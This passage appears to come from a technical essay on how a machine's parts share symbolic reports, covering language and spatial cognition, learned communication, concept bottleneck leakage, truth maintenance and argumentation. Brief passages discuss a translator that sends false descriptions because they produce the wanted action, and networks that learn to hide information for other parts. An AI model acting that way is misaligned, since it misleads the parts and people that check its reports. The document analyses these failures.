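The toddlers' failure depended on the size of the room. *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2005) cites an experiment by Learmonth, Newcombe and Huttenlocher in which children of 17 to 24 months did use a landmark together with the room's shape when the room had four times the floor area. Carruthers, discussing older children, suggested that a larger room gives a child time and a reason to think before walking to a corner, which might help those just acquiring the necessary language. This could be true of four-year-olds, but it is hard to believe of toddlers some four years younger than the age at which children in the earlier studies began to use "left" and "right". Room size affects adults too. In *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), adults who repeated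 speech relied more on the coloured wall in a larger room.

Ratliff and Newcombe list chicks, pigeons, fish and rhesus monkeys among the animals that pass versions of the test without language. Hermer-Vazquez and two colleagues replied that animals in such experiments usually get extensive training. Carruthers suggested instead that an animal might use the cues one after the other, first turning towards the coloured wall and then using shape to pick a corner, without joining the two facts in one thought. This is possible, but it weakens his own evidence, because students could pass the same way, and passing would then not show that they had formed a combined thought. The case for language would then depend heavily on the disruption caused by repeating speech.

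Ratliff and Newcombe tested that too. Students in the 1999 experiment had been told only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. Ratliff and Newcombe gave 19 students the same vague instructions. They told another 19 exactly what the task was, gave them a practice trial and varied the order of the conditions. A further 16 got the vague instructions and a spatial task in place of the speech. These students had to picture a block letter and say "yes" or "no" for each corner, depending on whether it was at an edge of the figure. The table gives the average number of correct searches out of four with the blue wall in place. Random guessing would score 1, and using only the shape of the room would score 2.

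| Instructions and second task | Without second task | With second task |
|---|---|---|
| Vague; repeating speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Explicit, with practice; repeating speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague; picturing letters | 3.56 | 2.06 |

Repeating speech impaired students' performance somewhat after vague instructions, but not significantly after explicit ones. Students who pictured letters did only as well as they would have using shape alone. The difference between the two tasks was only just significant, and the letter task involved a little language because students had to say "yes" and "no". A defender of Carruthers could also point out that the practice trial gave students a chance to put a plan into words beforehand. Still, if a spatial task disrupts the combination at least as much as repeating speech does, the 1999 result is poor evidence that language in particular does the combining.

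Later work mostly points the same way. *Spatial reorientation*, by Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, compared verbal and spatial second tasks and also found that the spatial ones interfered more. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* reports that meaningful speech disrupted reorientation only when instructions were unclear and there was distracting visual information. Repeating nonsense syllables had a similar effect to repeating meaningful prose, which is hard to explain if grammar is what joins the faculties. On the other side, *Spatial representation across species* defends a reorientation system that favours geometry, and treats language and maps as two human inventions that extend it. This role for language is easier to accept, because an extra way of remembering where something is can be useful without being necessary.

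In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson made a broader challenge, arguing that language is mainly a tool for communication and not for thought. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what other people believe. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language show little activity during many such tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues also cite features of languages that make communication efficient, such as that common words tend to be short.

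Carruthers had already discussed a man with aphasia whose language was essentially limited to nouns, but who could drive and manage his family's finances. He accepted that much of adult thought survives the loss of language. His theory was about thoughts that combine information from different modules. But driving and managing money presumably require many such thoughts, so the theory needs to specify which combinations depend on a sentence. Evidence from aphasia is less informative about the role of language in childhood, because these patients had used language for years before losing it, and it may have helped build the abilities they kept.

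### Two agents and a bundle of wires

Separate parts need some way to arrive at a common code. Jacob Beal (2001), in *An Algorithm for Bootstrapping Communications*, argues that human DNA holds too little information to specify the interfaces between all the brain's parts, so the parts would have to configure these themselves. He offers a program as proof that two parts can do so.

Two agents share a bundle of 10,000 wires, and neither knows how the wires are rearranged on the way to the other. In most cycles both agents receive the same scene, for example that Jim (subject) approached (verb) the lab (object) with a shovel (instrument). They then signal the scene to each other:

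1. When an agent first needs a signal for "shovel", it picks 100 wires at random. For the role "instrument", it picks a random number between 0 and 1.
2. To signal that the shovel is the instrument, it activates the shovel wires. If its number for "instrument" is 0.3, it sets 30 of them to +1 and 70 to −1.
3. In each cycle, one agent at random gets to read the other's signal without its own mixed in, and only that agent learns. If the scene includes a shovel, it marks every active wire as a candidate for "shovel". In later scenes with a shovel, it crosses out any candidate that is inactive.
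4. After four such scenes, it adds the surviving candidates to its own shovel wires. From the sixth, it starts to drop wires that the other agent doesn't use. It also changes its number for a role if the number it receives is clearly different.
5. An agent recognises "shovel" when at least 80 percent of its shovel wires are active, and it reads the role from the proportion set to +1.

The crossing-out works quickly because each word uses so few of the wires. A scene with a shovel and three other words activates about 400 wires, 300 of which have nothing to do with shovels. If the other three words are different in the next shovel scene, each of those 300 wires has about a 3 percent chance of being active again. About nine remain after the second scene, and probably none after the third.

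Each agent needs four turns at learning a word, and chance decides which agent learns each time. A word must therefore come up in training about 10.2 times on average, the same as the number of coin tosses needed to get at least four heads and four tails. Beal's main experiment had 50 nouns, with an average of three in a scene, and used 80 percent of cycles for training. Each noun came up in training about once every 21 cycles, so the agents needed about 210 cycles to agree on it. Twice as many nouns would each come up half as often, so learning time grows in proportion to the vocabulary. In practice, the agents shared most words after about 200 cycles and had settled the roles by about 500. After 1,000 cycles, they usually reproduced all 200 test scenes exactly.

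With fewer wires, words overlap more and the agents make more mistakes, but the increase is gradual. The capacity of the bundle depends on how many words an agent sends at once. If false recognitions had to be impossible for any combination of words, however large, 10,000 wires would allow only 500 words. If an agent sends at most six words at a time, Beal estimates a capacity of more than a trillion.

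Beal also gave the agents different experiences of the same scenes, using a smaller vocabulary. When only one agent received a random word, the other never understood it, but the word did no harm. The first agent received one noun as two features and the second received it as a single word, and they communicated it without trouble. Verbs were harder. The second agent received "approach" as "go" and "to", "retreat" as "go" and "from", and "move" as just "go". Each time the second agent received "go", the first might be using its wires for any of several verbs. These sets of wires had almost nothing in common, so the crossing-out left no usable signal for "go". The agents could still communicate "approach" and "retreat" through "to" and "from", but not "move", which had no component of its own.

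*Learning by Learning To Communicate* (Beal, 2007), a later doctoral thesis that Sussman supervised, proposes that the mind's specialists learn to cooperate by learning to communicate. Beal's defence slides cite Spelke's experiments as evidence that human intelligence comes from integrating specialists. In a simulated street observed by one vision program and one hearing program, the system found 156 relations in 83 minutes. It learned that a car always appears after a moderately loud sound, and it equated the cuckoo sound at a crossing with the "walk" light. The two programs agreed on signals without having to interpret them identically, and Beal treats differences in interpretation as a source of information. Such differences are risky in a machine whose parts check each other, because two parts that use "walk" for different things could appear to confirm each other while reporting different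 events.

### From people to machines

The human evidence does not show that a machine's parts need a common language to combine what they know. Fish manage the blue-wall task without language, and even Carruthers's theory is only about how people do it. If Fedorenko and colleagues are right that language is mainly for communication, that suits the proposal for symbolic reports, which needs symbols only in the messages. But people rely on words partly because they cannot send each other their brain activity. Engineers can connect two neural networks directly, so the success of human language does not show that symbols are the better choice for machines.

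Beal's model supports a more practical conclusion, that designers need not write the whole vocabulary themselves. But it leaves out a large part of the job, because the agents in the 2001 memo received "shovel" and "approach" as ready-made symbols, whereas a camera program must first recognize a shovel in the pixels. A vocabulary learned from shared experience also has no word for something that only one part can detect, which may be what that part most needs to report. The part would have to describe it by combining words that both parts already know. Beal's agents could combine words this way. Their vocabulary allowed more than 1.2 billion scenes, so almost every test scene was new to them, and they usually got all of them right.

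## Translating a numerical state into shared symbols

Beal's agents received ready-made symbols. The parts of a real machine start with measurements or vectors, so each part needs a translator. To build one, engineers choose a vocabulary, which determines what a report can include. They also set the boundaries between terms and write or train a procedure that assigns terms to each new case. In Gilpin's lidar interpreter, for instance, the vocabulary covers the size and movement of nearby objects. Anything without a term stays inside the part that detected it. The boundaries between terms also cause information to be lost, even when the vocabulary is adequate.

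### An object just under two metres wide

Suppose that a sensor measures an object as 1.9 metres wide, with a standard error of 0.2 metres, which is the typical size of its random error. The engineers have defined "large" as 2.0 metres or more. Since 1.9 is less than 2.0, the translator sends this:

```
(object 4, has size, not large)
```

We can calculate the chance that this is wrong by assuming that every width was equally likely before the measurement (a flat prior). If the errors follow a bell curve, the true width now follows one too, centred on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The boundary is (2.0 − 1.9) / 0.2 = 0.5 standard deviations above the centre, and about 31 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The report therefore omits a 31 percent chance that the object is large. A rule that treats any large, moving object near the car as a threat does not apply, and the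 car behaves as it would if the object were clearly small.

Whether that matters depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that braking for nothing does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake for a large object does 10. The expected harm is then 0.69 × 1 = 0.69 from braking and 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 from not braking, so the car should brake. With these values, it should brake whenever the chance of a large object is above 1 in 11. The sensor's engineers can't solve this by moving the boundary, because a parking program reads the same report and its errors do different amounts of harm.

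The label is also unstable. If the object is 1.9 metres wide and each measurement has an independent error, 31 percent of the measurements will be 2.0 metres or more. Two consecutive reports will disagree 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 43 percent of the time. In the Tempe car, the prediction step lost the object's history every time the label changed in this way.

Engineers have several remedies, none of them free:

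| What the translator sends | Report on this object | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of two terms | not large | hides a 31 percent chance of error |
| A third term for doubtful cases | size unknown | every rule needs an instruction for "unknown" |
| A term with a probability | large, 0.31 | receivers must combine probabilities correctly |
| An interval | 1.5 to 2.3 m wide | receivers need their own boundaries |

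Suppose the translator uses "large" only when the object is at least 90 percent likely to be large, and "not large" only when that likelihood is at most 10 percent. With this sensor, it would output "unknown" for every measurement between 1.74 and 2.26 metres. A cautious rule can treat "unknown" as "large", which would have helped here. But many cars are between 1.75 and 2 metres wide, so the translator would output "unknown" for much of the traffic. Averaging four independent measurements would halve the standard error and narrow this range, but the car would have to wait for three more measurements. If the average were still 1.9 metres, the chance that the object is large would fall to 16 percent.

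A probability lets the braking program weigh the consequences of braking or not braking, but only for the boundary that the translator used. A route planner might need the probability that the object is wider than 2.1 metres. For the measurement above, it is 16 percent. A much worse measurement, 1.5 metres with a standard error of 1.0, also gives a 31 percent chance of "large", but its chance of exceeding 2.1 metres is 27 percent. The planner cannot distinguish these two measurements if it receives only 0.31. Rules with several conditions also raise the problem of independence again. If "large" has a probability of 0.31, "moving" 0.9 and "near" 0.8, multiplying them gives 0.22, which is the right answer only if the three are independent. But a camera that works out width from the angle an object fills must also estimate its distance, and if it overestimates the distance, the object will seem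 both wider and farther away.

The interval in the table covers 95 percent of the bell curve. It serves the braking program and the route planner equally well, but it omits the word "large", so rules must use metres, which is less convenient. The sensible compromise is probably to send the term together with the measurement and its error. GURU's records have room for this because they include fields for units and uncertainty.

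### Conceptual spaces

Some of these losses come from forcing a continuous quantity into one of two words. In *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017), Lieto, Chella and Frixione recommend a representation halfway between a network's numbers and symbols, which comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Each object is a point in a space whose dimensions are recognisable qualities, such as weight, brightness or temperature, and the distance between two points measures how different the objects seem. A concept is a region of this space, and the centre of the region is the prototype, the most typical member. For everyday categories the region should be convex, which means that anything between two members is also a member. A program that has only the prototypes can divide the whole space into concepts by assigning each point to the nearest prototype.

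Each of these coordinates has a meaning on its own, unlike the entries in a neural network's vector. The coordinates also preserve how close an object is to the boundary, which "not large" leaves out.

Lieto and colleagues also use an old argument against the simpler remedy of attaching a degree of truth to each term. Suppose a zebra called Pina has polka dots instead of stripes. She is an excellent example of a polka-dot zebra, say 0.97, but a poor example of a zebra, say 0.2. These scores can't be degrees of truth, because "a zebra and polka-dotted" cannot be truer than "a zebra". In a conceptual space, Pina can be far from the centre of both regions and still close to the centre of their overlap. The woman in Tempe was a similar case, because someone on foot with a bicycle is both an odd pedestrian and an odd cyclist. But the argument only counts against degrees of typicality. Pina is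 certainly a zebra, however strange she looks, so a translator that reports the probability of "zebra" avoids the problem.

The designer must also decide how much each dimension counts, and that decision can change how an object is classified. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical pedestrian is 0.5 metres wide and moves at 1.4 metres per second, while a typical cyclist seen from the side is 1.8 metres wide and moves at 5 metres per second. A person walking a bicycle across the road is 1.8 metres wide and moves at 1.4 metres per second, so she differs from the pedestrian by 1.3 metres and from the cyclist by 3.6 metres per second. If one metre counts as much as one metre per second, she is closer to the pedestrian. If a metre counts three times as much, the distances become 3.9 and 3.6, and she is classified as a cyclist. The engineers don't have to draw a boundary by hand, but they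 do have to choose the dimensions and the weights. Lieto and colleagues set aside the question of how a system would acquire them.

### Grounding, and what makes two parts mean the same

Unlike "large", "pedestrian" has no definition in metres, and defining it with more words ("a person on foot") only raises the question of how the machine recognises a person. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in conditions not much better than this, but they could draw on a first language and experience of the world, which a program that has only symbols lacks.

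Harnad's solution builds symbols on two kinds of non-symbolic representation. *Iconic representations* are copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. An animal or machine can compare two of them to judge how alike two horses are. It cannot use them to decide whether something is a horse, because there are too many possible shapes and they blend continuously into the shapes of other things. For that it needs a *categorical representation*, a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them. It must learn most of these filters from experience, and Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn them. The category names are the basic symbols, and statements of the form "an X is a Y that is Z" can combine them into further symbols. This is a fairly good description of a modern camera network that outputs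 "pedestrian" to a rule-based program.

Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the machine itself and not only to the people who read them, and philosophers still argue about this. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) discusses John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces correct Chinese answers by following rules. It objects that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. Engineers who connect a camera to a braking program don't have to settle this question. They need only ensure that "pedestrian" in the camera's report depends reliably on pedestrians. Using English instead of formal symbols doesn't guarantee this, because text is just as ungrounded, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out.

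Two parts of a machine can ground the same word in measurements and still use it to mean different things. Suppose the lidar program uses "large" for objects at least 2 metres wide, and the camera program uses it for objects that fill more than 5 percent of the picture. Only the camera program would call a child standing right in front of the camera "large", and only the lidar program would call a distant lorry "large". In *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, hold that a symbol has its meaning only by agreement among those who use it, as a flag represents a particular country. For two programs, that agreement must be a written definition and a test. If engineers later lower the threshold for "large" to 1.8 metres in one program, they must make the same change in every other program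 that uses the word.

To test whether two parts mean the same thing by a symbol, we can give them the same scenes and look at how often and where they disagree. The count alone can mislead. Two sensors that define "large" identically but have independent errors of 0.2 metres will disagree about a 1.9-metre object 43 percent of the time, as often as one sensor disagreed with itself. Random errors like these produce disagreements close to the boundary and in both directions. If the parts mean different things, many disagreements will be far from the boundary and will follow a pattern, as with the child and the lorry. Parts can also agree while meaning different things, so the test scenes have to include cases where the two possible meanings lead to different answers. In the example from Marra and colleagues, a network that represented pedestrians as red lights would have passed any test in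 which the car only had to stop.

### Matching a vector to a phrase

Written definitions don't help with translation when one side is a vector that nobody can interpret. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes that a vector and a phrase have the same meaning if they produce the same belief in a listener.

The main example is a game in which two cars that can't see each other must cross an intersection. Two neural networks learned to play it by sending each other vectors of 64 numbers, in a code they had developed during training. People also played nearly 400 recorded games, communicating by typed messages. Nobody knew both languages, so there were no pairs of equivalent messages to learn from. But the vectors and the typed messages were about the same intersection.

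The method treats the listener as an ideal reasoner who knows how the speaker chooses messages. On receiving message *z* while in situation *b*, this listener assigns each possible situation *a* of the speaker a probability:

P(*a* | *z*, *b*) = P(*z* | *a*) × P(*a*, *b*) / (the same product, summed over all possible *a*)

The probabilities together are the listener's belief. To compare the belief *p* after a vector with the belief *q* after a phrase, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

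D = Σ *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Suppose, using invented percentages, that a certain vector leaves the listener 80 percent sure that the other car is to the north, with 10 percent each for east and west. The phrase "coming from the north" would leave the listener at 70, 15 and 15 percent, and "I'm moving" at a third for each direction. The divergence from the vector's result is about 0.026 for "coming from the north" and 0.46 for "I'm moving", so the translator chooses "coming from the north". In practice it averages the divergence over many situations.

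Matching beliefs can find a rare phrase that fits. A simpler method would pick the phrase that people typed most often in the situations where the networks sent this vector, which favours common phrases even if they convey almost no information.

Another option is to choose whichever phrase makes the listener do the right thing, but Andreas and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. One language has a name for each of three shapes, including "hexagon". The other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape, and this hexagon is large. The accurate translation of "hexagon" is "many", but "few" is the only word that guarantees the listener will pull the right lever. A translator that chooses words by the action they produce will therefore send a false description. In a car,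 such a translator might report a small, fast object as "large" because that makes the brakes come on. The brakes would work, but every other part that used the report would get the wrong size for the object, and any part that checked the report would find a contradiction even though the sensors had worked correctly.

Accurate beliefs also limit how much performance is lost through translation. If the reward in a simplified game lies between 0 and 1, and the average divergence is at most D, a listener who always chooses the best action loses at most √(2D). This guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. A divergence of 0.026 allows a loss of up to 0.23, and a divergence of 0.5 allows a loss of 1, the largest possible. To guarantee a loss below 0.05, D must be below 0.00125.

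The driving results were modest. A simulated human listener had to pick which of two situations a translated vector came from, and was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 77 percent with messages that people had typed. In the other direction, a network that received translated human messages was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent with another network's vectors. When a network played alongside a recorded human, 67 percent of attempts succeeded with matching beliefs, 67 percent with the simpler method and 64 percent with phrases chosen at random. Matching beliefs beat both alternatives in easier games, where one player had to identify a colour or a bird for the other. It seems to be the right criterion in principle, but in a task that resembles driving, the translator passed on only a little of what the vectors contained. It could choose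 only from phrases that people had used before, and not combine them into new ones.

### When no term fits

A translator that looks for the best phrase will always find one, even if it fits badly. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes how a system that explains plans in a user's own concepts can detect when a term is missing.

They tested it on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The program that plays doesn't work with skulls or ladders, only with the contents of the game's memory. The researchers specified ten concepts for each screen, such as being on a ladder or next to the skull. The classifiers that detect these concepts were right 99.72 percent of the time on average. Suppose a user now asks why the character didn't simply walk left, through the skull. The program searches for the condition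 that this move lacked:

1. It lists every concept, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left", that was absent when the move failed.
2. It samples other situations from the game in which the same move works.
3. It crosses out any concept that is absent in one of these, since the move evidently doesn't need it.
4. If a concept survives, the program offers it as the explanation. If none survives, the vocabulary lacks the right term.

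Even very accurate classifiers make too many errors for strict elimination, where a single error would rule out the correct answer. If a classifier is wrong 0.28 percent of the time and its errors are random, the chance of at least one error in 500 situations is about 75 percent. The program therefore keeps a probability for each concept and drops a concept only when its probability falls below 1 percent. It found the correct condition in every test. In one case its confidence was only 51 percent, because the condition held in most situations anyway, so its presence whenever the move worked was weak evidence.

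This test can still miss a gap in the vocabulary. If the true condition has no term, but some other concept happens to be present in every sampled situation where the move works, the program will report that concept instead of a gap. The answer also depends on which part of the game the program searches. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give an example in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, where the full condition for moving left is "not next to the skull, or has a sword". There is no sword on the first screen, so a search confined to that screen produces "not next to the skull", which is correct there but wrong later in the game.

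When a program finds a gap in the vocabulary, Sreedharan and Kambhampati want it to ask the user for more terms, perhaps by highlighting part of the picture for the user to name. They say that asking for the right terms is an open problem. A car has nobody to ask in the 5.6 seconds before a crash, but its translator could at least report that no term fits and attach the measurements. Engineers could add a term afterwards, perhaps with suggestions from tools that describe a network's activations in words.

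### Deciding through named concepts

Sreedharan's classifiers are separate from the program that plays the game and don't affect its behavior. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead build a network that bases its predictions on concepts. One half of the network turns a knee X-ray into scores for ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The other half receives only those scores and predicts how severe the arthritis is. A radiologist who disagrees with the bone spur score can change it and see how the prediction changes.

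Training can take three forms. In independent training, the second half learns from the correct concepts that people supplied. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that the finished first half produces. In joint training, the two halves learn together, and a weight determines how much accurate concepts count compared with accurate predictions. Koh and colleagues compared these with a standard network on the knees and on photographs of 200 species of bird, which had 112 concepts such as wing colour:

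| Training | Knees: typical error, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

In 2020, deciding through concepts did not increase the error for the knees, but raised it by 2 to 7 percentage points for the birds. Correcting two concepts reduced the error for the knees to about 0.3. When the researchers moved the birds to new backgrounds, the standard network misidentified 63 percent of them and the joint model 48 percent. Concepts were also more accurate when they formed part of the decision than when they were added later, so a translator attached to an existing network may be less accurate. Simple classifiers that tried to read the bird concepts out of a finished standard network had an error of 9 percent, compared with 3 percent in the bottleneck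 models.

One of the knee models was trained with very little weight on getting the concepts right. When the researchers replaced its concept scores with the correct values, its predictions got slightly worse instead of better. The second half of the model had apparently come to rely on something in the scores besides the concepts.

Researchers call this *leakage*. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. In training, the model can learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases that information, and the recommendation changes for reasons unrelated to the grade.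 *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that improved its score for "male" by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage is hard to notice, because the concepts can be accurate and the predictions don't get worse.

The formal definition of leakage uses *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its score carries more information about the final answer than the true concept does. It can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues trained models on an artificial task where the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is true. When they gave concept accuracy little weight in training, the score for one concept strongly predicted both the answer and the other concept.

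One way to prevent leakage is to train the two halves separately and pass on only a yes or no for each concept. By the definition that Parisini and colleagues use, such a model cannot leak. But this brings back the problem with the 1.9-metre object, because a yes or no cannot express doubt as a score can. The score, however, also leaves more room for leakage. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while a score with two decimal places can take 101 values and carry up to 6.7 bits. A network that learns together with the part that reads the score can use the spare capacity to pass on any other information that helps with the task.

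Recent measurements fit this, though they are thin. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives leakage scores for four designs, each from a single training run:

| Model | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (a vector for each concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
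| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Concept embedding models often match the accuracy of standard networks, without the drop that Koh and colleagues found for the birds. Parisini and colleagues attribute that accuracy mainly to additional information about the answer in the vectors. Other models have a bypass, a direct route from the input to the decision. Forcing such models to use the concepts alone can make them substantially worse at the task, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which relies for this on research from 2022. So designers still face a choice between lower accuracy and letting the network use information that is missing from its report.

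That information may be useful. The spread of a cancer, for example, should affect the treatment, and the problem is that the vocabulary has no term for it. It would be better for a machine's parts to send such information openly, in a separate vector beside the symbols, than to hide it in the score for something else. Developing the parts separately also gives some protection against hidden messages. If engineers finish a lidar translator before anyone writes the braking program, the translator cannot have learned to hide messages for that program, but it can learn to do so if they later train the whole machine together to drive well.

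*Measuring What Matters* explains that ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The concepts carry no hidden information because the decision doesn't depend on them, so ECBM's near-zero scores don't make it a solution.

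## How one part challenges another's report

Even a good translator will sometimes send a false report, so the machine's other parts need a way to challenge it. The machine must then decide which statements to withdraw, which to keep, and how to act if the dispute isn't resolved.

### Conclusions, reasons and sources

Suppose that the lidar interpreter sends this report, with its grounds:

```
(object 4, has property, avoid)
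  because  (object 4, has size, large)
           (object 4, moving, true)
  from     lidar, scans 310 to 312
```

Another part can object to the conclusion, to the reasons or to the source, and each objection affects different statements:

| Challenge to | Example | What the machine should withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| the conclusion | the vision software reports that the car can proceed | nothing yet, because it has two incompatible claims and no way to choose |
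| a reason | the vision software identifies object 4 as a cloud of steam, which is large and moving but harmless | "avoid", unless it has other grounds |
| the source | a rain sensor reports a downpour, in which this lidar is unreliable | everything that rests only on the lidar |

A challenge to a conclusion works in both directions, since "avoid" and "proceed" count against each other equally. The rain report works in only one direction, because it weakens the lidar's report about object 4, but nothing in that report shows that the weather is dry. A part can also contradict a reason behind another part's conclusion, for instance if the radar measures object 4 as stationary. That challenge works in both directions again, because the reason is itself a conclusion that the two parts dispute.

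Defeating a reason doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If object 4 is not moving after all, it could still be a lorry parked in the car's lane. So the machine has to distinguish statements it has no grounds for from statements it has grounds to deny.

### Truth maintenance

A *truth maintenance system* is a program that records what each belief rests on and withdraws beliefs that lose their support. Jon Doyle described an influential one in 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that a belief in Doyle's system needs at least one valid justification. A justification can have two lists of beliefs, and it is valid if the system currently holds every belief on the first list and none on the second.

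The second list allows for exceptions. Gilpin's reasonableness monitor could store its objection to the moving mailbox like this:

```
the description is unreasonable
  if believed:      a mailbox is crossing the street
  and not believed: something can propel the mailbox
```

If a weather sensor reports a hurricane, the system adds the belief that something can propel the mailbox. The justification for the objection is then no longer valid, so the system withdraws the objection and anything that depended on it. If the weather sensor turns out to be broken, the system restores the objection.

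Doyle's system also rules out circular support. Suppose the camera program reports a pedestrian because the radar program does, and the radar program reports one because the camera program does. Each report has a justification, although neither program has detected anybody. Parts that read one another's reports could easily get into such a loop, so a machine with a common language may need this protection more than any other feature of the system.

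When two beliefs contradict each other, the system traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and gives up one of those assumptions. De Kleer objected that this allows only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. If A and B are incompatible, the system works out the consequences of one and drops the other, even if a program needs to compare them. The system can also accept and drop the same belief many times before it settles. A machine whose parts disagree may have to keep considering both claims while more evidence comes in, so this method suits it poorly.

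De Kleer's alternative labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose the assumptions are that the lidar works (L), the radar works (R) and the camera works (C). The lidar measures object 4 as large and moving, the radar also measures it as moving, and the camera program reports that it is stationary. The labels are:

| Statement about object 4 | Holds if |
|---|---|
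| large | L |
| moving | L, or R |
| stationary | C |
| a threat, because it is large and moving | L |

The threat also follows from L and R together, but the label leaves that out because L alone is enough. Since the object can't be both moving and stationary, L and C can't both be true, and neither can R and C. De Kleer calls such a set a *nogood*. The system stops using conclusions that need every assumption in a nogood, and keeps the rest. If another part then shows that the lidar is faulty, "threat" loses its support, but "moving" keeps it because the radar still supports it. If only one sensor has failed, the nogoods also identify it as the camera, because C is the only assumption in both.

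The idea came partly from de Kleer's earlier work on faulty electronic circuits. A program predicted how a circuit should behave if every component worked. When a measurement contradicted the prediction, at least one of the components that prediction relied on had failed, and the program could suggest which measurement to make next. The parts of a car could find a faulty sensor in a similar way, though they would have less time for further measurements than someone testing a circuit on a workbench.

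The main difficulty is that *n* assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ combinations, which means 8 for three sensors and more than a billion for 30 assumptions. The labels don't list every combination, but they can still grow very large.

### The height of a building

In *The Art of the Propagator*, Radul and Sussman (2009) put a truth maintenance system inside the cells of Sussman's propagator model. These cells merge partial information from several sources. Their example is a well-known puzzle about measuring a building with a barometer.

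One way is to drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall. The height is half the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the square of the time. If the fall takes between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds, and gravity is between 9.789 and 9.832 m/s², the limits in metres are:

½ × 9.789 × 2.9² = 41.163 and ½ × 9.832 × 3.1² = 47.243

Another way to estimate the building's height is to compare shadows. A barometer 0.30 to 0.32 metres tall casts a shadow of 0.36 to 0.37 metres, and the building's shadow is 54.9 to 55.1 metres long. Since the sun is at the same angle for both, the building is between 54.9 × 0.30 / 0.37 = 44.514 and 55.1 × 0.32 / 0.36 = 48.978 metres tall.

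If both measurements are right, the height must lie in both intervals, so the cell keeps the overlap and records which measurements it depends on, omitting any that made no difference. When Radul and Sussman entered a sloppy timing of 2.9 to 3.3 seconds, the answer depended only on the shadows, so a later challenge to that timing would rightly leave the answer unchanged.

They then asked the building's superintendent, who gave the height as exactly 45 metres. Finally, they supposed that air pressure readings put it between 46 and 50 metres.

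| Sources believed | Height in metres | Sources the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| fall time | 41.163 to 47.243 | fall time |
| shadows | 44.514 to 48.978 | shadows |
| fall time and shadows | 44.514 to 47.243 | fall time, shadows |
| these and the superintendent | 45 | superintendent |
| all four | contradiction | superintendent, pressure |
| all except the superintendent | 46 to 47.243 | fall time, pressure |
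| all except pressure | 45 | superintendent |

The system traces the contradiction to the superintendent and the pressure reading. The fall time and the shadows are compatible with either one, so the system doesn't implicate them, and they can't show which of the two is right.

Rejecting a source also affects everything that the system inferred from it. Using the superintendent's figure and the shadows, the system could infer that the barometer was between 0.300 and 0.303 metres tall. When the pressure reading replaces that figure, the upper limit goes back up to 0.318 metres. The system updates this estimate without anyone having to remember that it depended on the superintendent's figure.

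But the system can revise only guesses on its own. Radul and Sussman also gave it a puzzle about which of five floors each of five residents lives on, and it could trace each dead end to the guesses responsible. It solved the puzzle after 63 dead ends, whereas a simple search would have examined 582 arrangements. When a contradiction involves only observations, the program stops and waits for the user to choose whom to believe, so a car in traffic would need some other rule.

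The records are not always accurate either. The system once listed the fall time among the grounds for the barometer's height, although the answer was the same without it. The intervals are also a problem because they treat measurement errors as if they had hard limits, which real sensors rarely have. If the pressure interval had started at 45 metres instead of 46, there would have been no contradiction. An interval that covers 95 percent of a bell curve misses the true value one time in 20, so a working sensor would sometimes contradict a correct report.

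### Which arguments survive

Even if a machine can't tell which observation is false, it can work out which arguments have been left without an answer. The standard theory comes from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It ignores the content of the arguments and considers only which of them attack which others. The most cautious way to apply it is this:

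1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept an argument once you have rejected all its attackers.
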